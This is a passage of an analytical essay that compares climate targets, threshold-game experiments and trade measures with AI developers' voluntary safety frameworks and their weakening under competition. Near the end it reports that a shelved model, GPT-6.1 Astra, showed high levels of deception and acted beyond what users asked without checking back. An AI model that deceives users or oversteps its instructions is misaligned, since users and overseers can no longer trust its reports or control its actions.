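No study appears to have measured whether climate rulings change emissions. Setzer and Higham include Giuseppe Naglieri's review of research on the impact of climate cases, and none of the studies it lists estimates a change in emissions. The review does cite evidence that rulings prompted new legislation in Ireland, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea. It also cites share-price studies, which found that lawsuits can lower the value of fossil fuel companies and that wins against governments raise the price of renewable energy stocks.

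Such an estimate would be difficult to make. Almer and Winkler's synthetic controls for Kyoto had a typical error of at least 7% of a country's base-year emissions, nearly three times the amount by which the Netherlands beat its forecast. A rough alternative is to count the laws that a ruling produces. If a ruling leads to one extra law, and Eskander and Fankhauser's average applies, emissions per unit of GDP would be about 1.8% lower after three years. But their estimate is uncertain, and a law that only tightens a target may reduce emissions much less than an average one.

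Cases against individual projects have had more visible results. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court ruled that planners assessing an oil well must count the emissions from burning the oil. The developer in that case stopped drilling at its Surrey site, and another company shelved plans for a coal mine in Cumbria. The net effect on emissions still depends on how much fuel buyers get elsewhere.

### Who should choose the number

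Critics object that judges have no mandate to set climate policy, because it involves trade-offs over taxes, jobs and energy prices that voters should decide. The Dutch judges answered that protecting rights is their job, and that they had ordered only the minimum and left the policies to politicians. Eckes and Mähönen defend a more modest role, in which courts make governments justify their targets with evidence. They argue that people subject to public power are entitled to reasons for how it is used.

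The 25% order was specific enough for anyone to check, but it rested on a debatable step, because the IPCC's range described rich countries as a group and did not assign 25% to each. The judges in the Shell appeal refused to derive one company's target from global figures in a similar way. Leaving the number to politicians, as judges did in Switzerland, avoids this problem and is easier to defend, but it achieves less because a government can more easily claim that it has already complied.

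Even a precise law and a clear court order may not be enough to enforce a climate target. New York's 2019 climate law requires a 40% cut in emissions by 2030, and state officials had until January 2024 to issue the regulations needed to achieve it. When they didn't, campaigners sued. Officials argued that the rules would impose "extraordinary and damaging costs" on residents, but a judge gave the state until February 2026 to issue them. The state appealed, which suspended the order, and by mid-2026 the governor was lobbying to weaken the law's targets.

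### A reason to promise less

Governments may promise less if courts can enforce their promises, and Germany shows how this can happen even after a law has passed. In November 2023 a Berlin court ordered the government to adopt the emergency programmes that its climate law required for transport and buildings, which had exceeded their annual limits. In 2024 parliament changed the law so that exceeding the limit in one sector no longer triggers an emergency programme if the country as a whole is on track. The change had support before the ruling, but the ruling increased the burden of keeping the old rule.

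Companies face this incentive more directly, because claimants often sue over misleading environmental claims and have won more than 65% of decided cases. In October 2025, for example, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies had misled consumers by advertising a goal of carbon neutrality. New cases of this kind fell from 58 in 2023 to 31 in 2025. Setzer and colleagues suggest that campaigners may hesitate to bring suits that could deter companies from keeping their commitments. Companies may also have become more careful about what they claim.

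Opponents of climate action can also penalize companies for making climate commitments. In February 2026 the asset manager Vanguard agreed to pay $29.5 million to settle a case brought by 13 Republican state attorneys general, who accused it of using its shareholdings to reduce coal output. Vanguard denied wrongdoing but agreed to withdraw its US businesses from climate coalitions and not to join groups that advocate specific emissions targets. In Brazil, two states withdrew tax benefits from companies whose environmental rules went beyond the law. Several large traders then left a voluntary agreement, in force since 2006, not to buy soy from newly deforested land in the Amazon.

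Governments can't avoid legal risk by having no target. The lack of a carbon budget was part of Switzerland's violation, and the International Court of Justice considers that a weak plan may break the law. Companies generally have more freedom to withdraw their climate promises. A Brazilian consumer group sued GOL over its carbon offsets after the airline had stopped advertising them, so companies that go silent can still face claims over past promises, but they give claimants less to use against them in future.

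## Danger thresholds and competition in theory and experiment

A danger line might restrain countries even if no court enforces it, provided that crossing it would hurt each country more than holding back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives fairly exact conditions for when this works. Economists have tested those conditions in experiments where students played for real money. The theory applies to any rivals who each gain by crossing a shared line, including coal-burning countries and AI developers.

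### Free riding

A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost, but the whole world shares the benefit. Each country therefore does best by letting the others cut while it doesn't, which economists call free riding.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put this in money terms with a game. In its simplest part, ten players each have ten cheap poker chips that they can keep or give to the group. Giving a chip costs a player €0.10 and pays €0.05 to every player, including the giver. The group gets back five times what the chip cost, but the giver gets back only half. The table shows what one player gains or loses.

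| | The other nine give all their cheap chips | The other nine give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The player gives ten chips | +€4.00 | −€0.50 |
| The player gives nothing | +€4.50 | €0.00 |

Giving nothing pays €0.50 more in either column, so a selfish player gives nothing whatever she expects the others to do. If all ten think this way, nobody gains anything, although they could have had €4 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In theory, talking beforehand doesn't help, because everyone has a reason to promise ten chips and then keep them. The tariff game that Downs and colleagues used has the same structure.

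### How a known threshold changes the game

Barrett and Dannenberg then added a catastrophe. Each player also has ten expensive chips, which cost €1 each and pay the same €0.05 to everyone. Every player loses €15 unless the group gives at least 150 chips. The cheap chips add up to only 100, so the group also needs 50 expensive ones, which stand for measures such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. A fair share is 15 chips, which costs each player €6.

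| | The other nine give 15 chips each | The other nine give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The player gives 15 chips | +€1.50 | −€20.25 |
| The player gives nothing | −€8.25 | −€15.00 |

Each player's best choice now depends on what the others do. If the others all give their fair share and one player gives nothing, she saves €6 but loses €0.75 in returns on the missing chips and €15 because the group falls short, leaving her €9.75 worse off. If the others give nothing, she can't reach 150 alone, so contributing would waste her money.

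This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one in which everyone contributes and one in which nobody does, and everyone prefers the first. Nobody needs to punish free riders, because free riding would bring on the catastrophe, which hurts the free rider too. The players only need to be confident that the others will contribute. Talking should therefore help, since nobody gains by breaking a promise that the rest are keeping.

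### Why uncertainty brings free riding back

Now suppose that the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely, and that nobody learns its value until the game is over. The group does best by giving all 200 chips, which removes the danger. But a player who keeps her ten expensive chips saves €10. She loses €0.50 in returns and raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 10%, an expected loss to her of €1.50, so her expected gain is €8.

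If all ten players do the same, the group gives only 100 chips and catastrophe is practically certain. Each player then ends up €10 worse off than if everyone had given everything.

With a known threshold, a single missing chip can trigger the whole loss. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, each chip lowers the expected loss by only €0.15, which is too little to justify spending €1. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how wide the range can be before cooperation stops being in each player's interest:

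widest range = loss from catastrophe ÷ (cost of an expensive chip − what it pays back to the giver) = 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

The number of players doesn't appear in this formula, so the condition is harder for large groups to meet. With 100 players, the same chips, the same possible loss and a threshold of around 1,500, the range would still have to be under 16 chips, which is about 1% of the threshold instead of about 10%. Climate change is less extreme than this because a few large countries produce most of the emissions, and each of them can noticeably change the total.

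### What players did

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an early experiment in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated part of the experiment, describes its design. Players in groups of six started with €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept the money they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

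At a 90% risk, sharing the cost equally would leave each player with €20, while giving nothing would leave each with €4 on average. Even so, only about half of the groups reached the target. At a 10% risk, giving nothing leaves each player with €36 on average, so selfish players have no reason to contribute and a known threshold doesn't help. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups missed the target narrowly, which is the worst way to fail because they had already paid most of the cost.

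Milinski's players could see what others had contributed but could not exchange promises. Barrett and Dannenberg let theirs do so. Each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a contribution of her own, neither of them binding, and then decided what to give. In 2012 they reported results from 400 students in 40 groups:

- With the threshold at exactly 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the catastrophe.
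- When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20 but the threshold was still 150, all ten groups avoided it.
- When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, all ten groups suffered the catastrophe. Only one had lowered the risk at all, to 93%.
- With both the loss and the threshold uncertain, all ten groups suffered it again, although three had lowered the risk to between 80% and 91%.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not stop players from cooperating, probably because even a €10 loss is more than a player could save by dropping out. In climate policy, people argue about both how bad the damage would be and where the danger starts, but in this game only uncertainty about where the danger starts stopped cooperation.

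Uncertainty about the threshold slightly raised players' pledges but cut contributions by about half. When players knew the threshold, they pledged 14.7 chips each on average, and groups gave 151 in total. When they didn't, they pledged 15.8 each, but groups gave 77. In the follow-up questionnaire, players said they had set their proposals to encourage others to give.

Both failures with a known threshold happened because one player gave far less than she had pledged. Only two of the 100 players in that version did this, and each ruined the result for nine others. A known threshold gives everyone a strong reason to cooperate, but if each player gives exactly the minimum, one defection is enough to make the group miss it.

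The 2014 paper tested the 15.8-chip limit by comparing five ranges with the same midpoint.

| Where the threshold could be | Groups out of ten certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Cooperation broke down as the range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the formula predicts. The figures in the first and last rows, for the narrowest and widest ranges, match those from 2012 exactly. Barrett and Dannenberg probably reused those groups, so these two rows don't count as a replication.

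Estimates of real climate thresholds are much less precise. Barrett and Dannenberg cite one estimate that the large polar ice sheets might tip at between 350 and 550 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Better science could narrow the range, but they warn that signs of an approaching tipping point tend to arrive late and may be false alarms.

### Later tests

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, examined whether a late warning could rescue a group. They objected that Barrett and Dannenberg's players made a single decision, whereas governments see what others have done and respond. They also noted that by the time a real warning came, governments would have lived with uncertainty for years and might no longer trust one another.

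Their 240 participants played in groups of six over ten rounds, with $40 each. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Uncertainty again undermined cooperation. Learning the narrower range increased contributions and lowered the risk of catastrophe, though not reliably, and learning the wider one didn't help.

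Hurlstone and colleagues also report an earlier finding more favourable to danger lines, that people who face a threshold in an unknown place contribute more than people who face no threshold. The 2012 game partly fits this, since purely selfish players should have given nothing and the groups gave 77 chips on average. About a third of the players gave exactly ten chips, all of their cheap ones and none of their expensive ones. An uncertain danger line can therefore raise contributions, but in these games it raised them far too little to prevent the catastrophe.

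Interim targets may help a little. Hurlstone and colleagues describe another experiment by Milinski and colleagues, in which groups that also had to reach a lower threshold halfway through were modestly more likely to reach the final one.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that results improved when players could tell each other how they felt about the game's prospects, because cooperative players were less likely to give up when the group fell behind. Committed free riders didn't change their behaviour.

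### Does review make players keep their pledges?

Under the Paris Agreement, governments make pledges and then review each other's progress. Barrett (2015) pointed out that, in theory, this review is "cheap talk", which carries no penalty and shouldn't affect behaviour. But people in other experiments had responded to disapproval even when there was no penalty.

Barrett and Dannenberg therefore tested it in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (2016), in which 195 students played in groups of five. Each player had five cheap chips and 15 expensive ones, with the same prices and returns as before. The threshold was between 50 and 100 contributed chips, and missing it cost every player €20. Within that range, contributing an expensive chip lowers a player's expected loss by €0.40 and pays her €0.05, but costs her €1, so a selfish player keeps it.

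Players first set a group target, then pledged, then contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as German schools do. Depending on the version, they did this after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. Everyone saw each player's average grade, but the grades had no effect on the payout.

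Review raised targets and pledges more clearly than it raised contributions. Players who expected a review after the pledges or at the end proposed group targets about 13 chips higher, and pledges rose along with the targets. Contributions didn't rise significantly in any version. They were highest with the final review, at 19% more than without any review. That would lower the average risk of catastrophe from 84% to 62%, a worthwhile reduction if the effect is real, but with only ten groups the difference could easily be due to chance.

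Players gave better grades for higher pledges when they had only pledges to judge, but pledges no longer affected grades once players could see the first contributions. At the end, a player who had pledged more got a worse grade than one who had contributed the same amount but pledged less. Average pledges were still higher with review than without it, even though these grades might have taught players to promise less, just as lawsuits might teach companies to.

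The presence of free riders predicted the outcome better than review did. Eleven of the 39 groups gave at least 75 chips, enough to make avoiding the loss more likely than not. Only one of those groups had a player who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that gave 50 or fewer averaged 1.7 such players each, and their more cooperative members gave less in the second stage. High pledges were common in successful and failed groups alike.

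### What games with students cannot show

Most differences between governments and these students make the real problem harder, and Barrett and Dannenberg list several. Countries state their pledges in different units, so it is hard to tell who is promising more. A country can make a large effort and still have high emissions, whereas in the game every chip counts the same. There are also more countries than players, and production can move to countries that don't cut. Milinski told Inter Press Service that "as groups get larger, cooperation goes down".

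The players were also equal in most of these games. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment with rich and poor players. For the first three rounds, the software forced poor players to contribute the maximum and rich players to contribute nothing. Without communication, the groups mostly kept to that pattern afterwards. When players could make pledges, rich players offered to make up the difference, and groups were much more likely to succeed.

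Other differences could help governments. They have dealt with each other for decades, can reward or punish one another in trade, and have far more at stake than €15. Students playing for pocket money may be a poor guide to how a finance minister would behave if scientists found a real tipping point close by. The experiments are better evidence of what changes when the threshold becomes uncertain than of how often real negotiations would succeed.

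A more basic problem is that the experimenters built a sudden loss into the game and a computer enforced it. Neither 2°C nor 1.5°C is a known threshold of that kind, so a country that helps push warming from 1.9°C to 2.1°C doesn't bring a foreseeable catastrophe on itself. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) shows mathematically that whether cooperation is feasible can depend on how risk falls as contributions rise. The 80% success rate therefore applies to a kind of threshold that the temperature goals have never been. If crossing a declared line doesn't trigger a sudden loss, other countries have to penalize those who cross it.

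### Trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer without declaring how much ozone loss would be dangerous. It sets limits and end dates for particular chemicals, such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. It also bans members from trading those chemicals, and some products that contain them, with countries that haven't joined.

A trade ban can change the incentives in the first payoff table. When everyone else contributes, a free rider gets €4.50 but would get €4 by contributing. If she also loses €1 in trade by staying out, she gets only €3.50 and would rather contribute. But if nobody else contributes, nobody imposes the ban, and staying out is still better. The threat turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, much as a known threshold does, and it works only if enough countries expect the others to take part.

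Every country eventually ratified the protocol. Its members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. Scientists advising them expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by around 2040 over most of the world, and later over the poles.

Replacing CFCs turned out to be fairly cheap. A small number of chemical companies made them, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. Many electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. Richer members also paid into a fund that covered poorer countries' costs of switching. Countries therefore had little to gain from staying outside the protocol, and a moderate penalty like the trade ban could outweigh that gain. Nobody can say how much of the protocol's success came from the threat of the ban, because members rarely had to carry it out and, as Downs and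 colleagues suggest, polluters may have been ready to make the early cuts anyway.

Fossil fuels are much harder to replace than spray-can propellants. Some CFC substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments extended the protocol to phase those down as well.

Technical standards can also make joining a treaty worthwhile. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of MARPOL, a shipping treaty that limited oil pollution by setting standards for tankers. As more countries adopt such a standard, the remaining countries gain more by adopting it, because a tanker barred from many ports isn't worth much.

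### Climate clubs

In 2015 Nordhaus, the economist who had suggested 2°C in the 1970s, proposed a "climate club" whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff wouldn't depend on a product's carbon content, because its purpose is to make staying out expensive. In his model, voluntary agreements without penalties achieved little, while modest tariffs could sustain a large club. Keeping members became harder as the carbon price rose, because they had more to gain by leaving.

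A club needs such a benefit to withhold from non-members. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that no country can be excluded from the climate benefits of its neighbours' cuts, so a group of willing countries that only cuts its own emissions gives others no reason to join.

Nobody has set up a club of the kind Nordhaus described. It would need changes to trade law, and countries facing the tariff might retaliate. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reports a laboratory test of linking trade to a shared good. The link could help or hurt, depending on how much players stood to gain from cooperating on trade compared with cooperating on the shared good. Even at best, theory predicts a coordination game in which players may settle on the bad outcome and could then lose the benefits of trade as well.

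### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism is the closest existing policy to a club, although it does less than one. Factories in the EU must hold permits for their emissions, which gives foreign rivals an advantage and can cause leakage. The border charge applies a similar carbon cost to imported steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. The European Parliament's *CBAM* also describes it as a way to encourage other countries to be more ambitious on climate.

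The EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) took full effect in January 2026, but importers haven't paid it yet. Certificates for their 2026 imports go on sale on 1 February 2027 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). The charge will rise until 2034 as the EU phases out free permits for its own factories.

Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, the charge depends on the carbon in each product. It doesn't cover most of an exporting country's emissions, such as those from its cars and from power stations that supply homes. A country can't avoid it by adopting a target. Exporters pay less only if their goods are cleaner or they have already paid a carbon price at home. In November 2026 the European Commission set rules for deducting such payments and explicitly included Turkey's emissions trading system (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country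 carbon costs under CBAM*). The deduction gives governments a good reason to price carbon themselves, since otherwise the EU collects the money.

The incentive is weaker for a large country that exports little to Europe. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, written for the think tank Sandbag, estimates that China's exports under the current rules would incur about €1.4 billion a year in charges by 2034 if they were as carbon-intensive as its average production. If China instead sent Europe its cleanest goods and sold the rest elsewhere, the charges would fall to about €300 million. Exporters could even gain overall, because EU prices would rise as EU producers lost their free permits. The flat steel that China sells to the EU under these rules is only 0.8% of what it makes, and one new low-carbon steelworks could supply most of it. If China only redirected steel that it would have made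 anyway, its emissions wouldn't change.

Manufacturers can also avoid the EU's charge on steel by making parts abroad and shipping those instead. To close this gap, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on 1 December 2026 to extend the charge to 417 more categories of goods made largely of steel or aluminium from 2028. The value of imports covered would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion a year, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). Both sides still have to adopt the deal formally.

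The same deal makes the charge easier to suspend. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that the deal allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that would harm the EU's internal market. A border charge also raises costs for companies that buy the imports, so exporters may reasonably doubt that the EU would keep it during a crisis.

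## How AI developers' declared limits have held up under competition

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, began declaring limits on their own work in 2023. They face the same temptation to free ride as countries do, because a developer that holds back a model gives up sales and research time while its rivals carry on. Some developers account for this in their limits by reserving the right to relax safeguards if a competitor doesn't have them.

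### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, report publicly on what the models can do, and protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. None of the commitments limited how capable a model could be.

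*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Anthropic got 80% and Apple came last with 13%.

Companies did best where keeping the promise cost them little. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which is also good marketing. The commitment to label AI-made images and audio had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make neither got full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the US government. Security for model weights averaged about 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% for this average, but the company scores it describes fit the lower figure.)

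A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish evidence, and describing in detail how they guard their weights could help thieves. The wording was also so vague that the two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of the scores.

High scores also don't show that the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which is the same selection problem as before. They recommend that companies report what they did differently because of their commitments. Researchers could then at least check those reports.

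Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by the time the AI evaluation group METR compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These thresholds are danger lines that each company sets for itself, much as each government sets its own target under the Paris Agreement.

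### How a frontier safety framework works

A typical framework has four steps:

1. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes the level at which it becomes unacceptable without extra protection.
2. It tests new models for that capability.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.
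4. If the safeguards aren't ready, it holds the model back until they are.

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In May 2025 it activated a stricter set of safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons. These include classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop these classifiers, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own.

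Anthropic is assessing its own policy, but its account is plausible and is the best available evidence that a framework changed what a developer built. Anthropic also says the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so the policy was easy to follow, and its success is little evidence of whether a developer would accept a halt of several months.

The tests in step 2 were much less decisive than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, but it admits that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for persuading other companies and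 governments to act.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the danger began. AI developers don't know where it begins either, and they also may not know whether a model has reached a line they defined themselves.

Whether a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research depends heavily on how the threshold is defined. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automation. The second test requires progress to double in speed, so that one year brings as much as two would have. If computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold. The new rate must also be double the fastest sustained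 rate from before AI contributed much to the research.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That seems close to the threshold, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has reached it, because in July 2026 the company revised the definition to exclude progress at a steady or slowing rate, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. One reasonable argument for the change is that a steady trend gives less reason to expect a runaway acceleration. Still, Anthropic wrote the definition, revised it twice in 2026 and decides whether its own models meet it.

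### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that relaxing its rules wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

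The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose one company releases a model that will help anyone plan a cyberattack. A second can argue that its own unguarded model would add little harm because attackers can already use the first, and a third can make the same argument with more justification. Each may be right about the harm it adds, but the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits the damage, but the fewer safeguards the rival has, the less the promise requires.

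Anthropic's policy had an exception too. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the exception in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version, published in October 2024, also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have taken the policy as an unconditional promise. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

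### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic wrote in its original policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer. On 24 February 2026 it published a rewritten policy without that commitment. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

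Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules that would bind everyone, and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for later thresholds. On that last point, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund give another reason, which is that a heavy penalty for reaching a threshold gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that it had.

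Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy also includes commitments that depend on competitors, and these apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
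| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |

Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless. Yet that situation led Anthropic to rewrite the policy, and the company considers it likely enough to prepare for. In such a race, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". The second promise is a sensible strategy in a coordination game, but it requires strong evidence about rivals' safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information.

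Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, but later came round to it. They had already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also stress that Anthropic didn't weaken any existing safeguards. But they think the old commitment made releasing a model without adequate protection more damaging to the company's reputation. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning to the rest of the world, and a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead won't cause the same alarm. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

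The commitment had never required a pause when Anthropic withdrew it. Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, unlike most of the 320 firms whose climate targets disappeared.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Two developers did hold back later in 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

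When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it lost what it had spent on a finished model and gave up a major improvement in working without human help. It was well placed to absorb the loss. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models, Sol and Luna, the week before. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for an upgrade.

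OpenAI stopped the release because the model failed to meet a company standard, but that standard was apparently not one of the published capability thresholds. Jain described faults in how the model behaved, whereas the thresholds concern what a model can do. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since few businesses want software that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. The case shows that a developer will cancel a model while competing with other developers, but it is weaker evidence that a declared danger line caused the cancellation.

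### Anthropic's delay

Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation, and didn't yet meet it. He reported no safety incident. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was still dissatisfied in January.

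A limit triggered this delay, but Anthropic adopted the limit shortly before applying it, and outsiders could not have held the company to it before then. Anthropic can also decide alone when it has met the standard.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Investors don't seem to have objected. The company had gone public earlier that month, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though the price may have risen for other reasons.

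The six-week delay may set AI progress back by much less than six weeks. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

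A second measure, which could matter more, is that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The estimates below assume that developers keep observing the wait as AI takes over more of the research.

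| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. They say the delay is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Häggström (2026) returns to his earlier comparison of the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says he thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 km/h.

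Outsiders also can't easily check what the company gave up by pausing. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would invite a whistleblower. A third pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn, which would have made the delay less of a disadvantage for Anthropic.

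Amodei argues that restraint can also benefit a company. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This may work for measures that are easy to adopt, but employees at AI developers seem to doubt that it is enough to slow the race. In July 2026, 1,386 people at frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create ways of pacing AI development.

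### What the law enforces

The one lasting effect of voluntary frameworks is that legislators copied them. Williams and Freund describe them as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. These laws mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing and, in some cases, to follow their own frameworks. None of them sets a limit on how capable a model may be.

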